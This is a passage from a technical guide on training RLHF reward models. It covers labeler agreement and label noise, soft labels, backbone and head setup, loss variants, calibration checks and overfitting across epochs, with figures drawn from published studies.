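Developers can lower the floor by collecting three labels for each pair and training on the majority vote, provided that some of the disagreement comes from pairs where labelers lean towards one response. If all pairs are equally hard and labelers agree 73% of the time, the majority of three labelers matches the prevailing view 93% of the time, and the floor falls from 0.44 to 0.25. If the agreement rate is the same but all the disagreement comes from pairs where each label is a coin flip, the majority vote on those pairs is equally random, and the floor stays at 0.37.

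Majority votes also overstate how much people agree. In the equal-difficulty case, taking the majority of three labels raises the reward difference that minimises the loss from 1.65 to 2.60, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting three labels per pair also costs as much as labelling three times as many pairs once. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label per pair for most of the training data and several per pair for a random sample, since the sample is enough to estimate the lowest loss the data allow.

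### Measured agreement

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see whether the results held for other people, OpenAI also hired a group of labelers without a screening test, and they agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier work on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a larger margin of error.

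| Labelers | Agreement | Floor if every pair is unanimous or a coin flip | Floor if all pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | 72.6% | 0.380 | 0.446 |
| InstructGPT, held-out | 77.3% | 0.315 | 0.387 |
| Researchers, summarisation | 73% | 0.374 | 0.441 |

So a loss of 0.45 on labels like those used to train InstructGPT could be nearly as good as possible. The highest possible accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. No model could do better if labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. If they disagreed equally often on every pair, a perfect model could reach 84%.

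HelpSteer2-Preference is a more recent example, but its agreement figures can't go into the formula because they are values of a weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people labelled each pair, and the raw labels scored 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

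Wang and colleagues selected labels and pairs for their agreement, so agreement was bound to rise. The final figure of 0.878, which they take as a sign of reliable data, applies only to the 7,118 pairs that remained. A reward model tested on pairs filtered in the same way will have a lower loss than it would on unfiltered pairs.

### Estimates of label noise in public datasets

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody can calculate agreement from them. Pan and colleagues instead used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that uses a classifier's predictions to flag labels that look wrong.

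| Dataset | Labelers | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues work with completions one at a time, so these rates shouldn't be treated as the probability that a preference label is wrong. For the three datasets with low rates, they marked each completion as high or low depending on whether its rating for a quality such as helpfulness exceeded a threshold. Deciding whether a completion is above average is often easier than deciding which of two is better, so a low rate doesn't guarantee consistent preferences.

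HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness) and SHP (the Stanford Human Preferences dataset) consist of comparisons. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they converted these into labels for single completions. If they marked chosen completions as good and rejected ones as bad, many flags would be false alarms, because an excellent answer can be rejected in favor of another excellent one.

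Meta's results suggest that the high rates are too high. If 39% of HH-RLHF's preference labels were flipped at random, no model could predict more than 61% of them, but Meta's reward models reached 72.0% on the helpfulness part and 74.7% on the harmlessness part. For SHP the limit would be 52%, and Meta's helpfulness model reached 80.0%, though on a much smaller selection of that dataset. Flagged labels are a good place to start looking for errors, but they don't replace asking a second labeler.

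The noise rates come from Cleanlab, and the optimal-transport method in the paper's title uses them to set how much data to ignore. The method matches the reward model's predictions to labels on completions with similar meanings and leaves the worst-fitting fraction unmatched, so those labels don't affect training. In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the three cleaner datasets and measured the error on unflipped test data. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.063 with this method, down from 0.083 with ordinary training. This is good evidence that the method can remove artificial mistakes, but it may treat a label that reflects a person's unusual opinion much like a flipped one.

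### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the single winner with a probability. If two of three labelers prefer B, the soft label for B is p = 2/3, and the loss for the pair becomes

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is B's score minus A's. This equals the average loss over the three separate labels, so it trains the model in the same way as keeping all of them. Its lowest value here is 0.637, at a reward difference of 0.69. A majority vote would instead record a certain win for B and push the difference up without limit.

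Developers with only one label per pair sometimes convert the stated strength of preference into a soft label. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of assigning probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of strength, and criticise such values as arbitrary. These probabilities determine the lowest possible loss, which is 0.199 for a pair at the strongest level and 0.647 at the weakest. Two teams could therefore report very different losses on the same pairs just because they assigned different probabilities. The conversion also assumes that stronger preferences are more widely shared, which developers can check only by collecting several labels for some pairs.

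Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, favour soft labels over majority votes, but note that a reward model that gives each completion a single score can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. If people divide evenly between a bland joke and one that half of them love and half hate, the two jokes may get the same score. Their model instead predicts an average reward and a variance for each completion. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. They fix the scale with two extra labels per completion, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. They report better results than other methods on four datasets with divided opinions.

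### Is disagreement error or information?

Whether to remove or preserve disagreement depends on its source. Pan and colleagues treat inconsistent labels as errors that a reward model will memorise and a policy will then exploit. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with divided labels for a similar reason. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues instead that people may disagree because a request is ambiguous, they interpret it differently or they hold different values. Averaging their answers or deleting the pair then hides a real division. For example, if half of users want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one, a confident label for either answer is wrong for half of them.

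Ghafouri and colleagues question both sides' assumption that every label expresses a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again months later. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This finding, from a position paper, concerns value-laden ratings, and the researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But it gives reason to doubt that random answers cancel out.

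Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree, as when one annotator calls the rejected response "normal" and another calls it "bad". *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from pairs that several people have labelled, and uses the estimates in training. This method could mistake an annotator with consistent but unusual views for an unreliable one.

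A direct way to tell carelessness from real differences between labelers is to show some of them the same pair again after a few days, with the order reversed. If two people agree 73% of the time, but one person agrees with their own earlier answer 90% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people. Assuming all pairs are equally hard, the lowest possible loss would then be 0.44 for a model that isn't given the labeler's identity and 0.21 for one that is. If people also agree with themselves only 73% of the time, giving the model the labeler's identity won't help, but clearer instructions or pairs whose completions differ more clearly might.

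This kind of analysis requires the individual labels and an identifier for each labeler. HelpSteer2's public data has no labeler identifiers, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the labeler. Developers can compute a majority vote or a soft label from the individual labels later, but they can't recover the individual labels from either one.

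## Setting up the model and running the training

The code that trains a reward model is short. The inputs need the most care, because the model can lower its loss by using any consistent difference between chosen and rejected completions, even one unrelated to quality.

### The backbone and the head

A reward model starts from an existing language model, called the backbone, because there are far too few preference pairs to teach it language from scratch. The backbone is usually an instruction-tuned model. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made a better reward model than the plain pretrained version. For InstructGPT, however, OpenAI got similar results starting from GPT-3 or from the supervised model.

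Reward models with larger backbones tend to rank pairs more accurately. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Reddit summarisation work with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their reward models ranked 62.8% of held-out pairs correctly with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower held-out loss than its 6-billion-parameter one, but they were less stable to train and needed much more compute, so OpenAI used the smaller model throughout.

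The backbone represents each token as a vector of d numbers, called its hidden state. A language model's last layer converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a linear head, which multiplies the d numbers by d learned weights and adds the results to get a single score.

The head reads the hidden state of the last real token, normally an end-of-text marker. These models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's can reflect the whole completion. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested standard reward models built on seven different backbones. They ranked 84% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly when scored at the last token, but only 48% to 60% when scored halfway through the completions.

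The ordinary loss trains only the final token's score, which leaves the intermediate scores close to noise. When Nikulkov added terms to the loss that pull each token's score towards the next token's score and the final one, the largest model reached 89% accuracy at the halfway point and was just as accurate at the end. This shows that the first half of a completion contains useful evidence.

### Formatting the two completions

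Both completions in a pair need to follow the same prompt, truncated at the same point, and use the same chat template (the fixed text and markers that separate a user's request from the answer). If only the chosen completions had an end marker, the model could reach a loss near zero by detecting the marker, without learning anything about quality.

Huang and colleagues put every Reddit post into the same template, then added a space, the summary and an end marker. If a post exceeded 512 tokens, they removed its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence. They also switched off dropout, which would otherwise give two identical completions different scores.

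Completions in a batch have different lengths, so developers fill the shorter ones with a padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against using the end marker for this, because supervised training ignores padding and the language model would then never learn to stop. Reusing the end marker would also shift where the reward model's score is read. Their code takes the score from the token just before the first padding token, which would be one token too early if the end marker counted as padding. In one of their examples, the score is 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 one token before that.

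### The loss in code, and what to log

The core of the training step, adapted from Lambert, looks like this in PyTorch:

```python
r_chosen = model(**chosen).float()      # one score per pair
r_rejected = model(**rejected).float()
delta = r_chosen - r_rejected

loss = -F.logsigmoid(delta).mean()
accuracy = ((delta > 0).float() + 0.5 * (delta == 0).float()).mean()
```

The last line counts a pair with equal scores as half right. Without that term, a model whose head starts at zero would have 0% accuracy at the first step instead of 50%.

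The loss, the pairwise accuracy, the mean reward difference and the standard deviation of the scores are worth logging on both training and held-out pairs. The loss can fall because the model orders more pairs correctly or because its scores have spread out, and the other three numbers help distinguish these two causes.

The mean score is much less informative than accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the mean score on held-out data had a standard deviation of 2.39 across seeds, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points. We would expect this, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Huang and colleagues removed this offset after training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

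Held-out results are also more useful when broken down by source. The 1-billion-parameter model ranked 62.8% of pairs correctly overall, but 77.1% in one batch of labels and 50.8% in another.

### What the first loss should be

If the head's weights all start at zero, every score is zero and the first loss is exactly ln 2, or about 0.693. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends either zeros or small random weights for the value head, a similar single-output layer that PPO uses to predict reward. The gradient that reaches the backbone is multiplied by the head's weights, so with zeros the first update changes only the head, and the backbone starts learning at the second.

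Huang and colleagues instead drew the weights at random, with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). The reward differences then vary from pair to pair with no relation to the labels. For small Δ, the loss is approximately

log(1 + e^−Δ) ≈ ln 2 − Δ/2 + Δ²/8

If Δ has mean zero and standard deviation s, the middle term averages zero and the last averages s²/8. The expected first loss is therefore about ln 2 + s²/8, which is 0.724 for s = 0.5. The approximation gets worse as s grows. At s = 1 it gives 0.818, while the exact value for normally distributed differences is 0.806.

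The size of s depends on how similar the two hidden states are. If their entries are around 1 in size, this initialisation gives scores of around 1 too. But both completions follow the same prompt and end with the same marker, so much of the score cancels in the difference. If the two scores have correlation ρ, then s = √(2(1 − ρ)), so a correlation of 0.875 gives s = 0.5.

The loss on a single batch is noisy. With 64 pairs and s = 0.5, the first value will usually fall between 0.66 and 0.79. Measuring the loss on all the held-out pairs before the first update gives a less noisy estimate. If the result is well above 1, either the starting scores are much too spread out or the code uses a different formula.

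### Batches and epochs

Ranking K completions gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so InstructGPT's rankings gave between 6 and 36 for each prompt. OpenAI found that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. Each completion appears in K − 1 comparisons, so the model could train on the same text up to eight times in that pass.

OpenAI solved this by putting all of a prompt's comparisons into the same batch. Each completion then contributes to only one update per epoch, and held-out accuracy and loss both improved considerably. This also saves compute, because the model scores each of nine completions once, while processing their 36 comparisons separately would require 72 scores. Since each completion appears in several pairs, it's also safer to split training and held-out data by prompt than by pair, so that no completion ends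 up in both.

Most developers train for only one epoch. OpenAI found that training for several epochs quickly worsened the held-out loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Meta also saw overfitting when it trained for longer. Another advantage of a single epoch is that the training loss at each step measures performance on new data, because the model has not yet been trained on those pairs.

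A small dataset gives very few updates per epoch. HelpSteer2-Preference has 6,766 training pairs, or about 106 batches of 64. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight epochs on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports training for two epochs on about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets.

| Reward model | Batch size | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
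|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 6B | 64 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 512 pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Pythia summarisation models, 1B to 6.9B | 64 pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Skywork, 27B | 128 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |

All four lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve.

### Variants of the loss

Researchers have proposed many changes to the pairwise loss. In the table, r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores, and the last column shows the loss when the two are equal.

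| Loss | Formula | Value at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | −log σ(Δ) | 0.693 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 1.313 for m = 1; 3.049 for m = 3 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | 0.693 × m |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) | 0.693 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ log σ(Δ) | 0.173 for γ = 2 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | m |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | m² |
| Temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | 0.693 |
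| Tempered log | (1 − σ(Δ)^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | 0.375 for t = −1 |
| Separate cross-entropy | −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r)) | 1.386 if both scores are 0 |
| Centring penalty | −log σ(Δ) + λ(r_c + r_r)² | 0.693 if both scores are 0 |
| Ordinal | −log P(stated strength of preference) | at most 1.946 for seven levels, with fitted thresholds |

Losses from different formulas can't be compared directly, or judged against 0.693 without an adjustment. For example, with γ = 2 and m = 1, a focal loss of 0.15 and a hinge loss of 0.9 are both only slightly better than the loss from equal scores. To compare models trained with different losses, developers can measure pairwise accuracy on the same held-out pairs. They can also compute the plain pairwise loss for every model, although this favours models trained on it, because other losses leave the scores on a different scale.

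**Margin and scaled losses** use the labeler's stated strength of preference. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If a dataset had equal numbers of each, a model that scored both responses in every pair equally would have a loss of 1.80. Margins also make the model overconfident. When 70% of labelers prefer B, a margin of 1 raises the best reward difference from 0.85 to about 1.43, which implies that 81% prefer B. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the dataset grew. Wang and colleagues' scaled loss instead multiplies the loss by the strength of preference. This has the same effect as including a strongly preferred pair several times, and doesn't require a larger reward difference.

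**Label smoothing** assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, though real disagreement is concentrated in close pairs. It uses soft labels with a fixed probability, which raises the lowest possible loss and stops the scores from growing without limit.

**Focal loss** concentrates training on pairs that the model gets wrong. The plain loss already does this to some extent, since its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. With γ = 2, the focal loss of a pair at Δ = 2 is 0.002 instead of 0.127, while at Δ = −2 it's still 1.65. The model often gets mislabelled pairs "wrong", so focal loss can increase their influence. Another version reduces the loss only on correctly ordered pairs.

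Hinge loss falls to zero once the reward difference reaches the margin m. This also stops the scores from growing, but the best difference is m whether 60% or 90% of labelers agree, so the difference no longer indicates how likely a labeler is to prefer one response over the other. Margin squared error also penalises differences above m.

**Temperature** divides Δ by a constant. The network can cancel this by multiplying its scores by the same constant, so temperature mainly affects the scale of the scores and the speed of learning. In DPO, 1/β acts as the temperature. The tempered log instead caps the loss of any one pair, at 0.5 when t = −1, so a confident mistake adds much less to the total than it would under the plain loss.

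Separate cross-entropy trains the model to classify the chosen completion as good and the rejected one as bad, much like the classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested. Adding a constant to both scores changes this loss but not the pairwise loss.

**The centring penalty** keeps the scores near zero by penalising the square of their sum, without directly changing the difference between them. If λ is 0.01 and both scores are 5, it adds 1.0 to the loss. It can help with numerical precision in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart in this format, and smaller differences disappear. Shifting the scores after training fixes the offset but can't recover differences lost to rounding.

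Ordinal losses can push the scores up without limit, as the plain loss can. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds. They also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds a loss term for each threshold and so penalizes large errors more.

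### How the variants compare

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on the same 80,000 pairs with eight different losses. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
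| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Separate cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

They conclude that the pairwise loss works best, but the first five losses are too close to rank, with one result for each and a sampling error of about half a point. Still, the experiment gives little reason to replace the plain loss. The choice of data mattered more than most of these changes to the loss. The same model trained with the plain loss on a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs scored only 88.1.

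Separate cross-entropy is clearly worse overall, which is some evidence against Sun and colleagues' view that classifiers are an effective alternative. It is weak in chat but had the best safety score, possibly because whether to refuse a dangerous request has a fairly absolute answer, while the rejected reply in an ordinary chat may still be good.

Wang and colleagues tested whether strength of preference helps, and whether comparisons are better than ratings. They collected both for the same prompts and responses and used them to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A regression model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings by minimising squared error, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. They then trained each preference loss from two starting points:

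| Preference loss | Starting from the instruct model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training started from the instruct model, the margin made no difference, while scaling added 1.2 points. The best preference loss and the regression performed almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them. Combining the two gave the best result, but those models had learned from both sets of labels, so the gain can't be attributed to the loss alone. The regression model's scores also have a fixed meaning, since they mostly stay between 0 and 4. The best combined model reached 94.1 after a further adjustment, but its scores on RewardBench then ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

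Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal losses with margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs, for 12 settings in all. The ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven. Across all 12, it averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for scaled, 69.1% for margin and 66.8% for soft labels. So it looks like the best choice on average, but it doesn't always win. For example, with Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2, soft labels scored 80.7% on RewardBench and the ordinal loss 76.8%.

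That comparison left out the plain pairwise loss, which appears only in a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B. In that test, the model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the one trained with the ordinal loss made 282. The average reward difference on those errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to mean that the ordinal model's mistakes are much less severe, but part of the drop may be only a change of scale. The penalty on thresholds probably keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while eight epochs of training give the plain model's scores plenty of time to grow. Dividing each average by the spread of that model's scores would make the comparison fairer.

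DPO's implicit rewards were less accurate than a separate reward model in two comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same pairs in the same order, and DPO had lower held-out accuracy at all three model sizes. In Nikulkov's tests, a reward model with a DPO-style loss was 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than a standard one. Huang and colleagues suggest that DPO is harder to optimise because a linear head can easily produce a large change in reward, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

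## Reading loss, accuracy and reward difference together

A loss value is easier to understand as a probability. Because the loss averages logarithms, exp(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. A loss of 0.65 gives a geometric mean of 0.52, only slightly better than the 0.50 that a model would get by chance, and a loss of 0.50 gives 0.61.

The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever the probabilities differ, and small values pull it down most. If a model gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 40%, the ordinary average is 65% and the geometric mean is 60%. The geometric mean also differs from accuracy. A model that gives 80% probability to its preferred response in every pair, and is right about 80% of the pairs, has a loss of 0.50, which gives a geometric mean of 61%.

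### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three reward models each rank 70% of the held-out pairs correctly. For a given model, the reward difference has the same size on every pair, and is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly and negative otherwise.

| Size of Δ | Stated confidence | Mean Δ | Loss | exp(−loss) | Best scale factor | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
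| 0.2 | 55% | 0.08 | 0.658 | 0.52 | 4.24 | 0.611 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.611 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.00 | 1.507 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.611 |

The model with differences of 0.2 is underconfident. Its differences imply 55% confidence, so its loss is close to chance even though it ranks 70% of pairs correctly. The model with differences of 0.85 is calibrated. The model with differences of 5 is so overconfident that each pair it misranks has a loss of 5.007, and its average loss is more than twice the chance value. At 70% accuracy, the loss returns to the chance value of 0.693 when the differences reach about 1.8, which implies 86% confidence.

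Mean Δ is no better as a measure of quality, because the overconfident model has by far the largest.

If a calibrated model has accuracy a, its loss must lie between 2(1 − a) ln 2 and H(a), the entropy of a label that is right with probability a. At 70% accuracy, these limits are 0.416 and 0.611. The loss is lower when the model's confidence distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones. For example, a model that is right on 85% of one half of the pairs and 55% of the other, and assigns those probabilities to its choices, has a loss of 0.555. A held-out loss well above H(a) means the scale of the rewards is wrong or the model's largest reward differences are often on pairs it gets wrong.

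### Rescaling the reward differences

Developers can separate scale from ranking by multiplying every Δ by the same factor, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The loss has a single minimum as this factor varies, so a simple search finds it. A positive factor doesn't change the order of the completions, so accuracy stays the same. The three models above all reach a loss of 0.611 after this rescaling, which shows that they differ only in scale.

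The loss after rescaling shows whether a high raw loss comes mainly from the scale of the rewards or from poor ranking. A factor of zero gives a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), the same as chance, so the loss with the best factor can't be higher than that on the pairs used to find it. If a raw loss of 1.5 falls to 0.61, the model has learned to rank but is overconfident. If it falls only to 0.69, with a factor near zero, the reward differences are almost useless for predicting the labels. A negative best factor means that the model tends to give higher rewards to the rejected completions.

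The factor also helps explain a small mean Δ. If labelers disagreed about many pairs, small differences may be correct, in which case the best factor is close to 1. A factor well above 1 means the differences are too small, perhaps because training stopped early. Rescaling also makes it fairer to compare DPO runs with different values of β, or models trained with different losses.

This method is usually called temperature scaling, where the temperature is one divided by the factor. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes both temperature scaling and isotonic regression for models that score the steps of a solution. Isotonic regression replaces the single factor with a rising step function fitted to the observed success rates. It can correct a model that is underconfident on small differences and overconfident on large ones, but it needs more pairs to fit reliably. With either method,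 it's best to fit on half of the held-out pairs and report the loss on the other half.

Scale errors matter whenever someone uses the probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) gives an example with models that predict outcomes. After Bradley-Terry training, the models identified the most likely outcome almost as well as before, scoring about 0.94 compared with 0.95. But the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities rose from 0.025 to between 0.43 and 0.48. The utility of decisions based on the old probability threshold fell from 13.2 to 10.3, and choosing a new threshold recovered nearly all of the lost utility.

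### Checking calibration in bins

Using a single factor assumes that the model is overconfident or underconfident in the same way at every level of confidence. Developers can check this by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction in each group with the model's accuracy there.

This check doesn't work if the dataset always stores the chosen completion first, because the first completion then wins 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that its diagrams cover only half of the probability range because the second item in its pairs is always the preferred one. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, solves the problem by adding a flipped copy of each pair with the opposite label. Developers can get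 the same result by binning pairs on σ(|Δ|), the model's confidence in whichever completion it prefers, and comparing that confidence with accuracy in each bin.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out pairs:

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence after multiplying Δ by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 61% | 59% |
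| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68% | 66% |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 75% | 74% |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 82% | 85% |

The model is overconfident in every bin, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows with confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of pairs in each bin, is 5.5 percentage points. Rescaling reduces the ECE to 1.7 points and the loss from 0.650 to 0.632. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 2 points on a sample of this size, so the remaining error could easily be due to chance.

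A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. One that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated and can't rank anything.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of a reward model trained on 186,000 user reactions in real conversations. Its scores are predicted satisfaction levels between 1 and 4, so the difference between two scores is not the log odds of preference. They therefore converted the difference to a probability with σ(a × difference + b), fitting a and b on half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench. (A pairwise model doesn't need b, because swapping two completions should turn a probability p into 1 − p.) On the other half, the model's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older model with 8 billion parameters.

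Peng and colleagues credit training their model to predict ordered levels of satisfaction, but the two models also had different training data. The conversion was also fitted and tested on the same benchmark, so the low figure may not hold for other kinds of text.

Their other test, which doesn't depend on the conversion, kept only pairs with a score difference above 0.2. About half remained, and the model ranked 87% of these correctly. Its accuracy on all the pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so it must have ranked only about two thirds of the other pairs correctly. Developers could send these uncertain pairs to a stronger judge or a person.

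*RewardUQ* reports ECEs below 10 points for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, but those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. Low average confidence alone therefore doesn't show that a model is underconfident. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives ECEs from 5.2% to 26.7% for three models on RewardBench, but these measure calibration in rating single completions as bad, normal or good, so they can't be compared with the pairwise figures.

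### Why held-out loss gets worse after the first epoch

Spreading the scores further apart can keep lowering the training loss, but on held-out pairs it lowers the loss only a little where the model is right and raises it a lot where the model is wrong. Doubling the differences of the calibrated model above, from 0.85 to 1.7, raises its loss from 0.611 to 0.678 without changing its accuracy.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to items that appear in very few comparisons. In its example, item 1 has a true reward of 1 and items 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The dataset compares items 1 and 2 a thousand times but items 1 and 3 only once. Item 1 has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever item wins, the loss is lowest when the winner's score is infinitely higher than the loser's. So there is a 27% chance that full training scores item 3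 infinitely higher than item 1, and a policy trained on these scores would then choose item 3.

Stopping training early limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all the scores start equal, one gradient step moves each item's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses, so the score of an item with a single comparison barely moves. Their analysis gives every item its own score, but a reward model can learn about one completion from similar ones, so the argument probably applies best to unusual kinds of text.

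They fix this by softening the labels during training. After each epoch, the new label is (1 − β) times the old one plus β times the model's predicted probability. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The experiments on language models used β = 0.7. If the model gives an observed preference a probability of 60% after the first epoch, the label changes from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the reward difference that minimises the loss becomes 0.94 instead of infinity. With suitable step sizes, the scores of frequently compared items reach sensible values before their labels soften much. The labels of rarely compared items move towards 50%, which keeps their scores close together.

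The researchers tested this on prompts and completions from HH-RLHF, with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with softened labels the loss kept falling. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models started to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained against the softened-label models kept improving. On Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained against them differed significantly.

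These results come from small models, and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlike those of real people. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, training with their method can settle only where all scores are equal, which gives a loss of ln 2. Developers therefore still have to stop training at the right time, and the researchers found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint after each epoch. No independent test of the method seems to have been published.

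In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give newer evidence of the overfitting itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Held-out loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. After three, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which they take as a sign of memorisation. Since accuracy fell too, spreading scores can't fully explain the rise in held-out loss.

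Verhoeven and colleagues also compared each pair's predicted probability when it was in the training set and when it was held out. The gap was largest for pairs on which people had a strong preference. Training increased the reward differences on these easy pairs, but the increase didn't carry over to similar pairs in new data. The loss for one dataset included a margin based on the strength of preference, which could have caused this, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, whose loss had no margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had similarly found that the training loss on the strongest preferences quickly falls to zero while the model learns surface patterns.

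One epoch is only a default, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several research groups got strong results from two or more. A second epoch can improve the ranking while making the scores too large, so a rising raw loss alone isn't enough reason to reject the extra epoch. If the loss is steady or falling after the scores are rescaled, the model has only become overconfident. If the rescaled loss rises too, the earlier checkpoint is better.

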